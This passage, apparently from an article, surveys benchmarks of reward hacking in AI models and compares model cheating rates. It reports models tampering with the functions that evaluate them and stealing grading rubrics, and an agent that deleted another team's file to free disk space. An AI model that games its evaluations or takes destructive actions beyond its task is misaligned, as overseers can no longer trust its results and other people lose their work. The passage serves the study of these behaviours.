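*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, including tampering with the functions used to evaluate their work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none of the shortcuts, while a DeepSeek model had the highest rate, 13.9%. Rates also vary widely between tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. The model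 used elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric, which is different from changing the grade.

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

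In these figures, the most capable models are not the ones that cheat most. The figures don't measure how often a model takes control of a reward channel, because Gray Swan counts as cheating not only tampering with a scorer but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The deletion did free up space, so no measurement was false.

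A low rate also doesn't show that a model is indifferent to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, and that a model that seeks reward may still behave well. To find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra seeks reward, researchers would have to change its beliefs about the grader, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did with o3.
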